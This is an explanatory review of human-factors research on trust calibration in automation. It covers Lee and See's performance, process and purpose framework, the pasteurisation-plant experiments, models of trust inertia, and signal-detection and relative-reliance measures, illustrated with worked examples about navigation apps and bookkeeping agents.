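# Trust calibration in automation: explaining an agent's process, purpose and performance

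## Trust, reliance and the three kinds of information behind them

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it arose because people follow automated advice when it is wrong and ignore advice from the same source when it is right. For example, a driver follows a navigation app into a traffic jam, then a week later ignores its correct route around an accident, though the app may be equally reliable on both days.

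The same two errors do more harm on ships and in factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. It also describes the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See proposed that three kinds of information help people trust such systems to the right degree: what the system does, how it works, and why its designers built it.

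### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An agent is an automated system that recommends or takes actions on a person's behalf. Lee and See also count people as agents, which lets them apply findings about trust between people to machines. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something if the agent fails. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's advice or leaving a task to it.

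An agent's trustworthiness is what it can actually do for a person's goals in a given situation. People over-trust an agent when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness and under-trust it when their trust falls short, which Lee and See call distrust. An explanation is information that helps a person understand what an agent does, how it works or why it exists, whether it comes on a display, in a manual or during training.

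Trust and reliance usually go together, but people sometimes have one without the other. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of someone who says that their navigation system finds the best route at rush hour but stays on the standard route anyway. The statement can be sincere. In their account, the driver compares what the system is likely to deliver with what is likely to happen without it. A driver who got through quickly yesterday may expect the usual road to be clear and see no reason to leave it. Conversely, drivers with little confidence in their own sense of direction may follow an outdated system even though they judge its weaknesses accurately.

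Another example is software developers, many of whom use AI coding assistants even though they distrust the assistants' accuracy. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point this out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. They criticise researchers who measure trust by the share of suggestions developers accept, since time pressure, the task and the consequences of an error also affect what people accept.

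Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of trust. In their standard model of trust in organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Lee and See, whose review is also a standard reference, prefer to define trust as an attitude. Intentions and behaviour also reflect workload, self-confidence and other influences, and a definition that includes these makes it hard to tell what trust contributes.

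### Misuse and disuse

The older literature has its own terms for errors of reliance, misuse and disuse. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished these from use and abuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it, which may encourage misuse and disuse by others.

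Misuse in this sense involves no bad intent. A pilot who leaves too much to an autopilot misuses it. Later authors tend to speak of over-reliance and under-reliance, and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) already explains "misuse" and "disuse" in nearly those terms.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, and trace those alarms to a mistake about base rates. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 per cent of the flights without one. Pilots will hear about ten false alarms for each true one, so they have good reason to grow sceptical even though the alarm never misses a fault. Designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is will unintentionally cause this problem.

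Lee and See link misuse to over-trust and disuse to under-trust. This link does not always hold, for the reasons shown in the navigation example, and Parasuraman and Riley list mental workload and risk alongside trust among the influences on use.

### Performance, process and purpose

Performance information describes what an agent does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the user's goals. An example is a navigation app's record of predicting the arrival time to within five minutes on nine of the last ten commutes.

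Process information describes how the agent works, which lets a person judge whether its method suits the situation. For example, a navigation app that uses current traffic without forecasting changes may send a driver to a side road that fills up before the car gets there.

Purpose information describes why the designers built the agent, what use they meant it for and whose goals it serves. Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which someone is using the automation as its designers intended. The driver of a tall lorry who follows a navigation app made for passenger cars is not using it as intended, and the route may include a bridge too low for the lorry.

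The lorry driver's case also shows why a good track record is not enough. Thousands of car commuters could truthfully vouch for the app, but their experience would be no evidence about bridges. Similarly, nine good commutes on quiet roads are weak evidence about rush hour unless the driver knows something of how the app plans. Information about process and purpose helps people judge how far a record of performance applies in new conditions. It does not settle the matter alone, because a driver can know exactly how an app chooses routes and still be unable to say whether that method is adequate today.

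### Where the three came from

The scheme grew out of research on trust between people. In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished three expectations: that the natural and moral order will continue, that people in their roles are technically competent, and that they will honour their fiduciary obligations to put others' interests before their own. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann welcomed this attempt at order but objected that Barber had sorted expectations by their content without explaining the social mechanisms behind them.

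Two years after Barber, the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published *Trust in close relationships*, a survey of established couples that also found three components of trust. Predictability concerns a partner's specific behaviour, dependability concerns the partner's stable qualities, and faith is confidence that the partner will be caring in an uncertain future. Muir extended these models to machines from 1987 onwards, combining Barber's expectations with the components from the study of couples.

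The names performance, process and purpose come from Lee and Moray (1992), who had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it on three scales. According to Lee and See, changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while whether there was a fault showed most strongly in the process ratings. So participants could tell the dimensions apart to some extent, at least when answering a questionnaire about them.

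Mayer and colleagues identified a similar set of three factors in their work on organisations. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is how far someone's motives align with those of the person trusting them. Lee and See matched this list, Barber's list, the list from the study of couples and eleven others to their own three headings. The table shows four of these matches.

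| Source | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Technical competence | Persistence of the natural and moral order | Fiduciary responsibility |
| *Trust in close relationships* | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

The studies fit the three categories less neatly than the table suggests. Only seven of the 14 studies that Lee and See sorted have an entry in every category, and process is missing most often, with no entry for five studies. Lee and See also separate performance from process inconsistently. They name predictability as an element of performance but list it under process when the same word appears in a 1967 study.

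Of the three kinds of information, process differs most from its counterpart in trust between people, which is integrity. People can recognise that a colleague keeps to decent principles without knowing how the colleague thinks, but they need some grasp of an algorithm's method to see whether it works for the case at hand. The parallel with integrity therefore gives designers little help in deciding what to explain. Purpose also differs from its counterpart, benevolence, which is goodwill towards a particular person. Lee and See locate the purpose of automation in its designers' intentions, though whether machines can have purposes of their own is disputed.

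### Levels of abstraction

The study of couples presented the components of trust as a progression in which partners learn to predict each other's behaviour, then come to see each other as dependable, and eventually have faith in each other. Zuboff observed a similar order among operators adapting to new technology, and Muir expected trust in machines generally to follow it.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation part II* (1996) tested Muir's model in two experiments on a simulated process-control task. Models of trust between people captured some of the results, but trust developed in an unexpected order, with faith important early, then dependability, and finally predictability. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust based on that description, before they had seen much of its behaviour.

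Lee and See resolve the conflict by treating the three kinds of information as levels of abstraction. Performance is the most concrete because people can observe it directly. Process is more abstract because it concerns a lasting property of the agent, which people often have to infer from what they observe. Purpose is the most abstract because it involves attributing an intention. Trust can begin at any of these levels, depending on the information available. Two people who have just met may have only each other's behaviour to judge by. Someone unpacking a new device has no record of its behaviour, but has a box and a manual that state its purpose.

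The evidence that trust develops in fixed stages was weak even for couples. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the 1985 study seriously under-powered and says that research on how trust develops is still scarce. A survey of established couples is also better suited to showing that the components of trust are distinct than to showing the order in which they develop. Rempel now describes the components much as Lee and See do, as expectations about behaviour, dispositions and motives that differ in how abstract they are.

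People also reason from one level to another. A driver who notices that an app keeps choosing roads past the same chain of petrol stations will form a view about whose interests it serves. Someone who knows that an app's makers designed it to save fuel can guess at its method and will not be surprised by a slow route. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when the levels contradict each other, as it does when managers profess one intention and act on another. They also expect trust based on several levels to be more robust than trust based on reliability alone. Rempel reports a related finding from couples followed over two years, in which partners' interpretations of each other's motives after a conflict explained changes in trust better than their behaviour did.

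The three levels may not carry equal weight. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, which is a judgement of performance. For years afterwards, most of the evidence for process and purpose as separate influences came from correlations between questionnaire answers and use. Such correlations cannot show that giving people information about process and purpose would change what they do.

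### Appropriate trust

Lee and See's first advice to designers is: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They reason that automation can't be completely reliable because of design errors, poor maintenance and unforeseen conditions. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and one user expects it to be right in 90 while another expects 65. A reassuring message that raises both expectations by ten cases brings the cautious user to 75, which is closer to 80, but it brings the other user to 100, so that user now believes the agent never fails.

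Appropriate trust doesn't prevent every error. If the cautious user would be right only 60 times in 100 without help, and cannot tell the agent's good advice from its bad, the best policy is to follow the advice every time, even though this leads to 20 mistakes in 100. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be the right choice even when some of the outcomes will be wrong.

Lee and See also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to rely on appropriately. These two goals can conflict, because high performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, but leave open how far good displays and training could remove the need to choose.

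People who measure trust can easily overlook Lee and See's rule when they also want a product to spread. Baltes and colleagues found that studies with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon equated trust in coding assistants with adoption or a high acceptance rate. By that measure, a developer who accepts insecure code counts as a success. Baltes and colleagues also note that explanations do not consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it. Under Lee and See's rule, lower trust is not a failure when the explanation has revealed a real error.

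## How trust forms and turns into reliance

Information about an agent improves how someone uses it only by changing what the person believes, and several steps lie between belief and action. Lee and See model these steps as a loop in which information shapes trust, trust contributes to reliance, and reliance produces new information.

### From information to reliance

A dairy operator, for example, might be able to run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operator starts with information, which comes mostly from a display because people can rarely watch automation directly. The rest comes from reputation, gossip and earlier experience. The operator uses this information to form beliefs, such as that the controller keeps the flow of milk close to its target. Those beliefs lead to trust, which Lee and See treat as a partly emotional evaluation of the beliefs. They take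 this order from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, whose theory holds that beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour.

Whether the operator then intends to use the controller depends partly on trust, but also on workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching it on, and self-confidence, which here means confidence in running the pump by hand. Curiosity can also influence the intention, since operators sometimes accept worse output for a while to learn how a controller behaves. An operator who firmly intends to use the controller may still fail to do so, either because there is no time to engage it or because they set it up wrongly. If the operator does engage it, how well the pump runs depends partly on things like maintenance. The display shows the result, and the loop starts again.

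An explanation acts at the start of this loop, on the operator's beliefs. An operator may read it, believe it and trust the controller more, yet keep working by hand because switching to automatic control is too much trouble at the time. So an experimenter who sees no change in behaviour after an explanation cannot tell from this alone whether the explanation failed to change people's beliefs or something later in the loop blocked its effect.

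### Reasoning, categories and feelings

Lee and See describe three routes by which people take in information. The analytic route is deliberate reasoning, in which the operator estimates how often the controller will fail and how serious a failure would be, and compares that with the benefits. This reasoning takes time and attention, and even expert decision makers seldom make such calculations consciously.

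In the analogical route, people judge by category, rule or reputation. They trust an engineer they have never met because they know how engineers train and who regulates them. They judge machines the same way. In one study, people thought that a news-only television set provided better content than a general-purpose set. Gossip works similarly. People usually respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings, but Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that gossip counteracted this when it understated how often false alarms occurred.

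In the affective route, trust forms through emotion. One mill operator Zuboff interviewed used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and said of the computerised control room, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." Lee and See hold that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse, and that existing trust affects which information people notice and how they interpret it.

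A correct explanation may therefore leave trust unchanged for several reasons. Suppose the controller floods the dairy floor, and the next day the operator gets an accurate memo saying that a faulty valve caused the flood and that engineers have replaced it. An operator with six other tasks may not work through the explanation. One who has classed the controller with other unreliable gadgets may see no reason to reclassify it, and one who still feels uneasy may read the memo as an excuse.

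The evidence that emotion matters this much comes mostly from outside automation. Before healthy participants in a gambling task could explicitly recognise which choices were risky, they began to avoid those choices and showed a bodily stress response when about to make them. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse, although such patients can still reason. A gambling task is very different from work in a control room, and Lee and See acknowledge that little research had examined how interface features affect emotion.

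### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Much of the evidence about how trust changes during use comes from a simulated milk plant. In Muir and Moray's version, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that reaches the right temperature becomes product, cooler milk returns to the vat, and overheated milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry, and can set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

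The names performance, process and purpose come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each by hand or automatically. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and the experimenters made a pump respond inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Yang, Schemanske and Searle write in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that the ratings rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall.

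Muir and Moray varied the accuracy of both the pump and the display that reported its flow. Each could be exact, have a constant error or have a varying error. Operators used the automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it more. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size, and a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. Operators may learn to correct for a pump that always delivers a tenth too much, which would explain this result. Riley similarly found that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

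A later replication complicates the finding that trust began with faith based on a written description of the automation's purpose. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and had twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba operate it. The analysis excluded three who let it crash. After the students first used the automatic pump, ratings of dependability accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45 per cent for faith, and dependability remained the best predictor throughout. In a further experiment with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor at first, but faith predicted trust best once participants felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked.

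The replication is small, and its questions may have favoured dependability. Asking how far someone can "count on the pump to do its job" is close to asking how far they trust it, so the two answers should agree. The result casts doubt on faith as the usual starting point, but it does not show that a statement of purpose has no effect. Testing that would require giving the statement to only some participants, whereas all the students in the replication had the same training. Faults also had weaker effects in the replication. Errors in the pump's control had no clear overall effect on trust, while a display with varying errors lowered it from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale.

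### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment added ratings of self-confidence. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the controller and were confident in their own skill, and to use the controller when their self-confidence was low. Gao and Lee later turned this into a computational model, which Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass describe in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*. In the model, trust follows the automation's perceived performance, self-confidence follows the person's own perceived performance, and the gap between trust and self-confidence determines whether the person or the automation controls the next step.

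Two people with the same trust in an agent can use it differently. In a study of a navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they could find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Self-confidence can also be wrong. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found in 1993 that participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on the participants' own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. Suppose an agent is right 80 times in 100 and its user knows this. If the user expects to be right 85 times in 100 but is right only 65 times, they will reject the agent and make 15 more errors per 100 decisions than the agent would. Explaining the agent further will not help, because the user's trust in it is already accurate. The user needs feedback on their own decisions.

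The comparison between trust and self-confidence may work differently when the partner is a person. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) let participants hand over a simulated pump to either an automatic controller or someone they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was related to delegation in both, but more weakly with the supposed colleague. Participants also delegated more to the supposed colleague if they thought others saw them as less trustworthy, but this belief had no such effect with the automation. One possible reason is that people share responsibility with a colleague but feel solely responsible when working with a machine.

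### Inertia

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to their 1992 ratings. It makes trust on each trial depend on trust on the trial before, on the plant's output and on whether a pump failed. In a simple linear form, this is:

T(t) = a·T(t − 1) + b·P(t) − c·F(t) + e(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P(t) is the plant's output, and F(t) is 1 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate the weights a, b and c from the ratings, and e(t) is what the other terms leave unexplained. The weight a produces inertia. If a is 0, operators judge every trial afresh, and the closer a is to 1, the longer an old impression lasts.

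According to Lee and See, a time-series equation explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance in the 1994 experiment. Some of this close fit may reflect habit, because an operator who rarely switches modes is easy to predict from the previous trial. In Jieun Lee's replication, the simple correlation between trust and time spent in automatic mode was only 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variance.

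A worked example shows how inertia produces errors of trust. Put trust and the controller's capability on the same scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that trust closes a quarter of the gap between them on each trial:

T(t) = T(t − 1) + 0.25 × [C(t) − T(t − 1)]

C(t), the controller's capability on trial t, replaces output and faults in the first equation. Trust and capability start at 0.8. A fault then cuts capability to 0.4 for three trials before engineers repair it.

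| Trial | Capability | Trust after the trial | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.80 | None |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 too high |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.225 too high |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.17 too high |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.17 too low |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.13 too low |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |

The operator over-trusts the controller while it is faulty and under-trusts it once it works again, although trust moves in the right direction on every trial. If the controller were not repaired, trust would take eight trials to come within 0.05 of its true capability. An operator who learned of the fault from the display, and believed the display, could adjust immediately.

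### How errors of trust sustain themselves

The last three rows of the table apply only if the operator keeps using the controller. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.6 would switch to manual control after the third trial, because trust is then only 0.57. The repair comes just after that, so this operator never sees the repaired controller working and has no reason to switch back. An operator with the same trust but a self-confidence of 0.5 keeps using the controller, and trust is back at 0.70 three trials later.

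People who stop using automation may not see that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust failed to recover fully in the 1992 experiment when the automation improved. The problem is worst with agents that carry out actions, such as a pump controller, because nobody can watch them work while they are switched off. With a system that highlights possible targets on a screen, people can ignore the advice and still see whether it was right. In driving studies that Jieun Lee reviews, trust recovered fully after a failure as drivers gained more experience of the system. Continued exposure may explain why trust recovered more fully in these studies than in the 1992 experiment.

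Over-trust can also sustain itself. An operator who trusts a controller checks it less often and misses some of its faults, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

Together, these two loops can turn small initial differences into large ones and push people towards fully manual or fully automatic control. Of the nine operators in Jieun Lee's analysis, three ran the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. For the same reason, when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust and use it less than its later reliability would justify. Operators can break the cycle by trying out a controller they distrust, at the risk of losing some output.

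Designers may not be able to avoid such problems by setting people's initial trust at a suitable level. Hussein and colleagues describe an attempt by Clare, who modelled operators supervising several uncrewed vehicles. The model predicted that lower initial trust would improve performance because operators would step in more often. Clare tested this by presenting the automation in a positive or negative light. The groups performed equally well overall, but operators with lowered trust made more errors, possibly because stepping in so often overloaded them. Lowered trust helped only frequent video gamers, who worked faster.

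### Inferring one basis from another

Operators rarely have complete information about the three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose), so they infer one from another, like the driver who judged whose interests an app served by the petrol stations on its routes. The resulting expectations may not match what the controller does, which Lee and See call poor correspondence, or may contradict each other, which they call poor coherence. If the manual describes the controller as gentle on the pump, but the controller keeps jerking the pump from one speed to another, the operator has reason to doubt both the manual and the controller.

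Lee and See claim that trust is sturdier when it rests on several bases, drawing mainly on research on trust between people. In the dairy, an operator who understands the mechanism could trace a failure to a blocked pipe and go on trusting the rest of the system. But sturdier trust is not necessarily more accurate, because someone with a good theory of how a controller works can also use it to explain away a fault that should worry them.

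### Later changes to the model

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reorganised the model around three forms of trust, which McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from experience of the system. Hoff and Bashir also separate what people learn before using a system, for instance from its reputation, from what they learn while using it. A manual can therefore affect trust from the start, but experience may later outweigh it.

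In Lee and See's model, self-confidence competes with trust when someone decides whether to rely on an agent. Hoff and Bashir instead list it among the causes of situational trust. Lee and Moray's 1994 data favour Lee and See's model on this point, because ratings of trust and self-confidence were independent.

The evidence for different parts of these models is uneven. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation with trust of 0.41 for characteristics of the automation and 0.16 for characteristics of the person. It included too few studies of the surroundings, such as the task or the team, to calculate an effect. A 2021 meta-analysis of trust in AI, which McGrath and colleagues also discuss, found that surroundings matter, including the level of risk and how long a team has worked together.

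Yang and colleagues revised the account of how trust changes from trial to trial. They had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and rate their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A failure also lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. So people judged the aid partly by how it affected their own results.

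This asymmetry can keep trust permanently below the agent's actual reliability. Suppose that each success closes a tenth of the gap between trust and 1, while each failure removes a fifth of the current trust. With an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, trust will settle at an average of about 0.67. If successes and failures had equal weight, it would settle at 0.8.

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) model trust as ordinary memory, without a special mechanism for it. Each experience leaves a record of the situation, the choice and the outcome. When facing a new choice, the simulated person blends the outcomes of similar past situations, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. The researchers applied the model to a visual search task in which people chose between an instant automated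 hint that was right 70 per cent of the time and a human commander's hint that was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the automation's reliability was close to people's ratings.

In this model, the strength of a memory depends on a sum of terms t^(−d), one for each encounter with the experience, where t is the time since that encounter and d is the rate of decay. If d is 0.5, an encounter 16 trials ago contributes a quarter as much as one on the last trial. In the worked example above, where a quarter of the gap closes each time, it contributes about one-seventieth as much. Old failures therefore fade much more slowly if trust works like memory, particularly when the present situation resembles the one in which they happened.

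## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Resolution and specificity matter because trust can match an agent's overall capability and still be wrong for a particular task.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose a software agent answers two yes-or-no questions for bookkeepers: whether an invoice duplicates an earlier one, and whether an expense is tax-deductible. It answers 96 per cent of the duplicate questions and 64 per cent of the tax questions correctly. Out of 50 questions of each kind, it gets 48 and 32 right, or 80 per cent overall. Three bookkeepers have different expectations of it.

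| Bookkeeper | Expected accuracy on duplicates (actual: 96%) | Expected accuracy on tax (actual: 64%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Clara | 96% | 64% | 80% |

All three are perfectly calibrated towards the agent as a whole. But Anna's trust lacks functional specificity, the degree to which trust is matched to an agent's particular functions. She under-trusts the agent by 16 points on duplicates and over-trusts it by 16 points on tax. Ben knows which task the agent does better, but his trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. He expects a gap of 4 points between the two tasks, when the actual gap is 32. Only Clara has the right level of trust for both tasks.

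Trust also varies in temporal specificity, which is how closely it follows changes in capability over time and between situations. If the tax rules change every April and the agent's makers take a month to update it, its answers about tax will be worse during that month. A bookkeeper whose trust has high temporal specificity will check more of those answers in April than in May, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity will go by the agent's average accuracy all year. The inertia in Lee and Moray's equation reduces temporal specificity.

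People seem to differ in how closely their trust follows an automated system's capability. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' trust hardly changed. They also cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants who scored high on complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, and low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

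### Right on average and wrong in the particular case

Functional specificity is useful even to someone who cannot tell which individual answers are wrong. Suppose Clara would get 76 per cent of the tax questions right on her own. If she accepts all the agent's answers about duplicates and answers the tax questions herself, she gets 86 out of 100 right, 48 on duplicates and 38 on tax. Anna, who sees no reason to treat the two tasks differently, gets 80 right if she accepts all the agent's answers.

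A person can know how often an agent is right without knowing which of its answers to accept. Suppose a bookkeeper knows that the agent gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and therefore accepts 80 of its answers and reverses the other 20. If the 80 accepted answers are the right ones, the bookkeeper's final score is 100. If they include all 20 wrong answers, the score is 60. If the bookkeeper picks the 80 at random, the score averages 68, from 64 right answers accepted and 4 wrong ones reversed. The rate of acceptance matches the agent's reliability in all three cases, but in the last two the bookkeeper would have done better to accept everything, for a score of 80.

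To complement an agent, a person needs to accept its recommendations if and only if they are correct (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). How close anyone can come to this depends on the kind of errors the agent makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If the agent always misjudges phone bills that mix private and business calls, a bookkeeper can learn to check phone bills. If its errors have no pattern, the bookkeeper can only sensibly accept all of its answers or none.

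### The acceptance table

To see whether people accept the right answers, researchers sort decisions by whether the advice was correct and whether the person accepted it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the results using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and how readily they accept advice in general.

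| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here means that the person wrongly accepted bad advice, whether or not the machine sounded an alarm. Chen and colleagues list a fifth outcome, in which someone overrides wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong answer. This can happen only when there are more than two possible answers, as when a bookkeeper has to choose which of a dozen accounts to charge.

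Chen and colleagues also label each outcome with a state of trust, so accepting wrong advice counts as over-trust. But a single case isn't enough to show over-trust. Clara knows exactly how reliable the agent is on duplicates and has good reason to accept all 50 of its answers, yet two of them will be wrong, and accepting those two would be labelled over-trust.

The table gives two error rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Neither rate is informative alone, since a person can bring under-reliance to zero by accepting all advice, or over-reliance to zero by rejecting it all.

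A third measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), describes how well the person tells right advice from wrong. The model behind it assumes that each answer seems more or less convincing, and that the person accepts every answer above some threshold. Right answers should seem more convincing on average, and d′ is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong one, in standard deviations:

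d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Someone who becomes more willing to accept advice lowers the threshold, which raises both shares but leaves d′ unchanged.

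### An explanation that raises accuracy and weakens discrimination

Suppose a bookkeeper makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an agent that is right in 80 of them. At first the agent gives only its answers. Then its makers add a short explanation to each answer, and the bookkeeper works through 100 comparable cases.

| Measure | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
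| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 76 |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the explanation, the bookkeeper accepts far more wrong advice and is worse at telling it from right advice. Measuring only accuracy would miss this, because accuracy rises. It rises because the agent gives four times as much right advice as wrong, so the bookkeeper accepts 12 more right answers and only 6 more wrong ones.

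The gain therefore depends on how good the agent is. If the agent were right in only 50 cases out of 100 and the bookkeeper accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice, accuracy would fall from 62.5 to 55. The gain is zero when the agent is right two-thirds of the time. An explanation that looks helpful in a test with a good agent can do harm on a kind of case the agent handles badly.

The bookkeeper would score 80 by accepting every answer, which is higher than the score either before or after the explanation. Even with a d′ of 0.67 and the best possible threshold, the bookkeeper would score only slightly above 80, and would do so by accepting nearly every answer. A score of 85 would require a d′ of about 1.5. So if all errors are equally serious, a bookkeeper with weak discrimination should accept every answer. This policy has an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent, meaning that the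 bookkeeper catches none of the agent's mistakes, which matters if some are much more serious than others.

### Starting from the person's own answer

The acceptance table does not show what the person would have decided without the agent. Someone who accepts a right answer may have recognised that it was right, or may already have had the same answer in mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, and then give a final answer, a procedure taken from research on how people use human advisers.

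They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because such cases do not show whom the person relied on. Two measures cover the rest:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right first answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

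Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. To apply them to the worked example, suppose the bookkeeper's first answers are right in 62 of 100 cases, and the bookkeeper never changes an answer that matches the agent's.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Correct final answers before the explanation | Correct final answers after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
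| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 10 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |

After the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 33 to 73 per cent, and relative self-reliance falls from 83 to 33 per cent. The breakdown also shows that the over-reliance rate includes errors the bookkeeper had already made before seeing the agent's answer. Before the explanation, the bookkeeper accepted ten wrong answers, but eight of these matched the bookkeeper's own first answer, so the agent misled the bookkeeper only twice. After the explanation, the agent misled the bookkeeper eight times.

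Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The agent was a text classifier that was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the agent's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without the highlighting and 38.9 per cent with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance did not clearly differ, at 71.9 per cent without the highlighting and 69.5 per cent with it.

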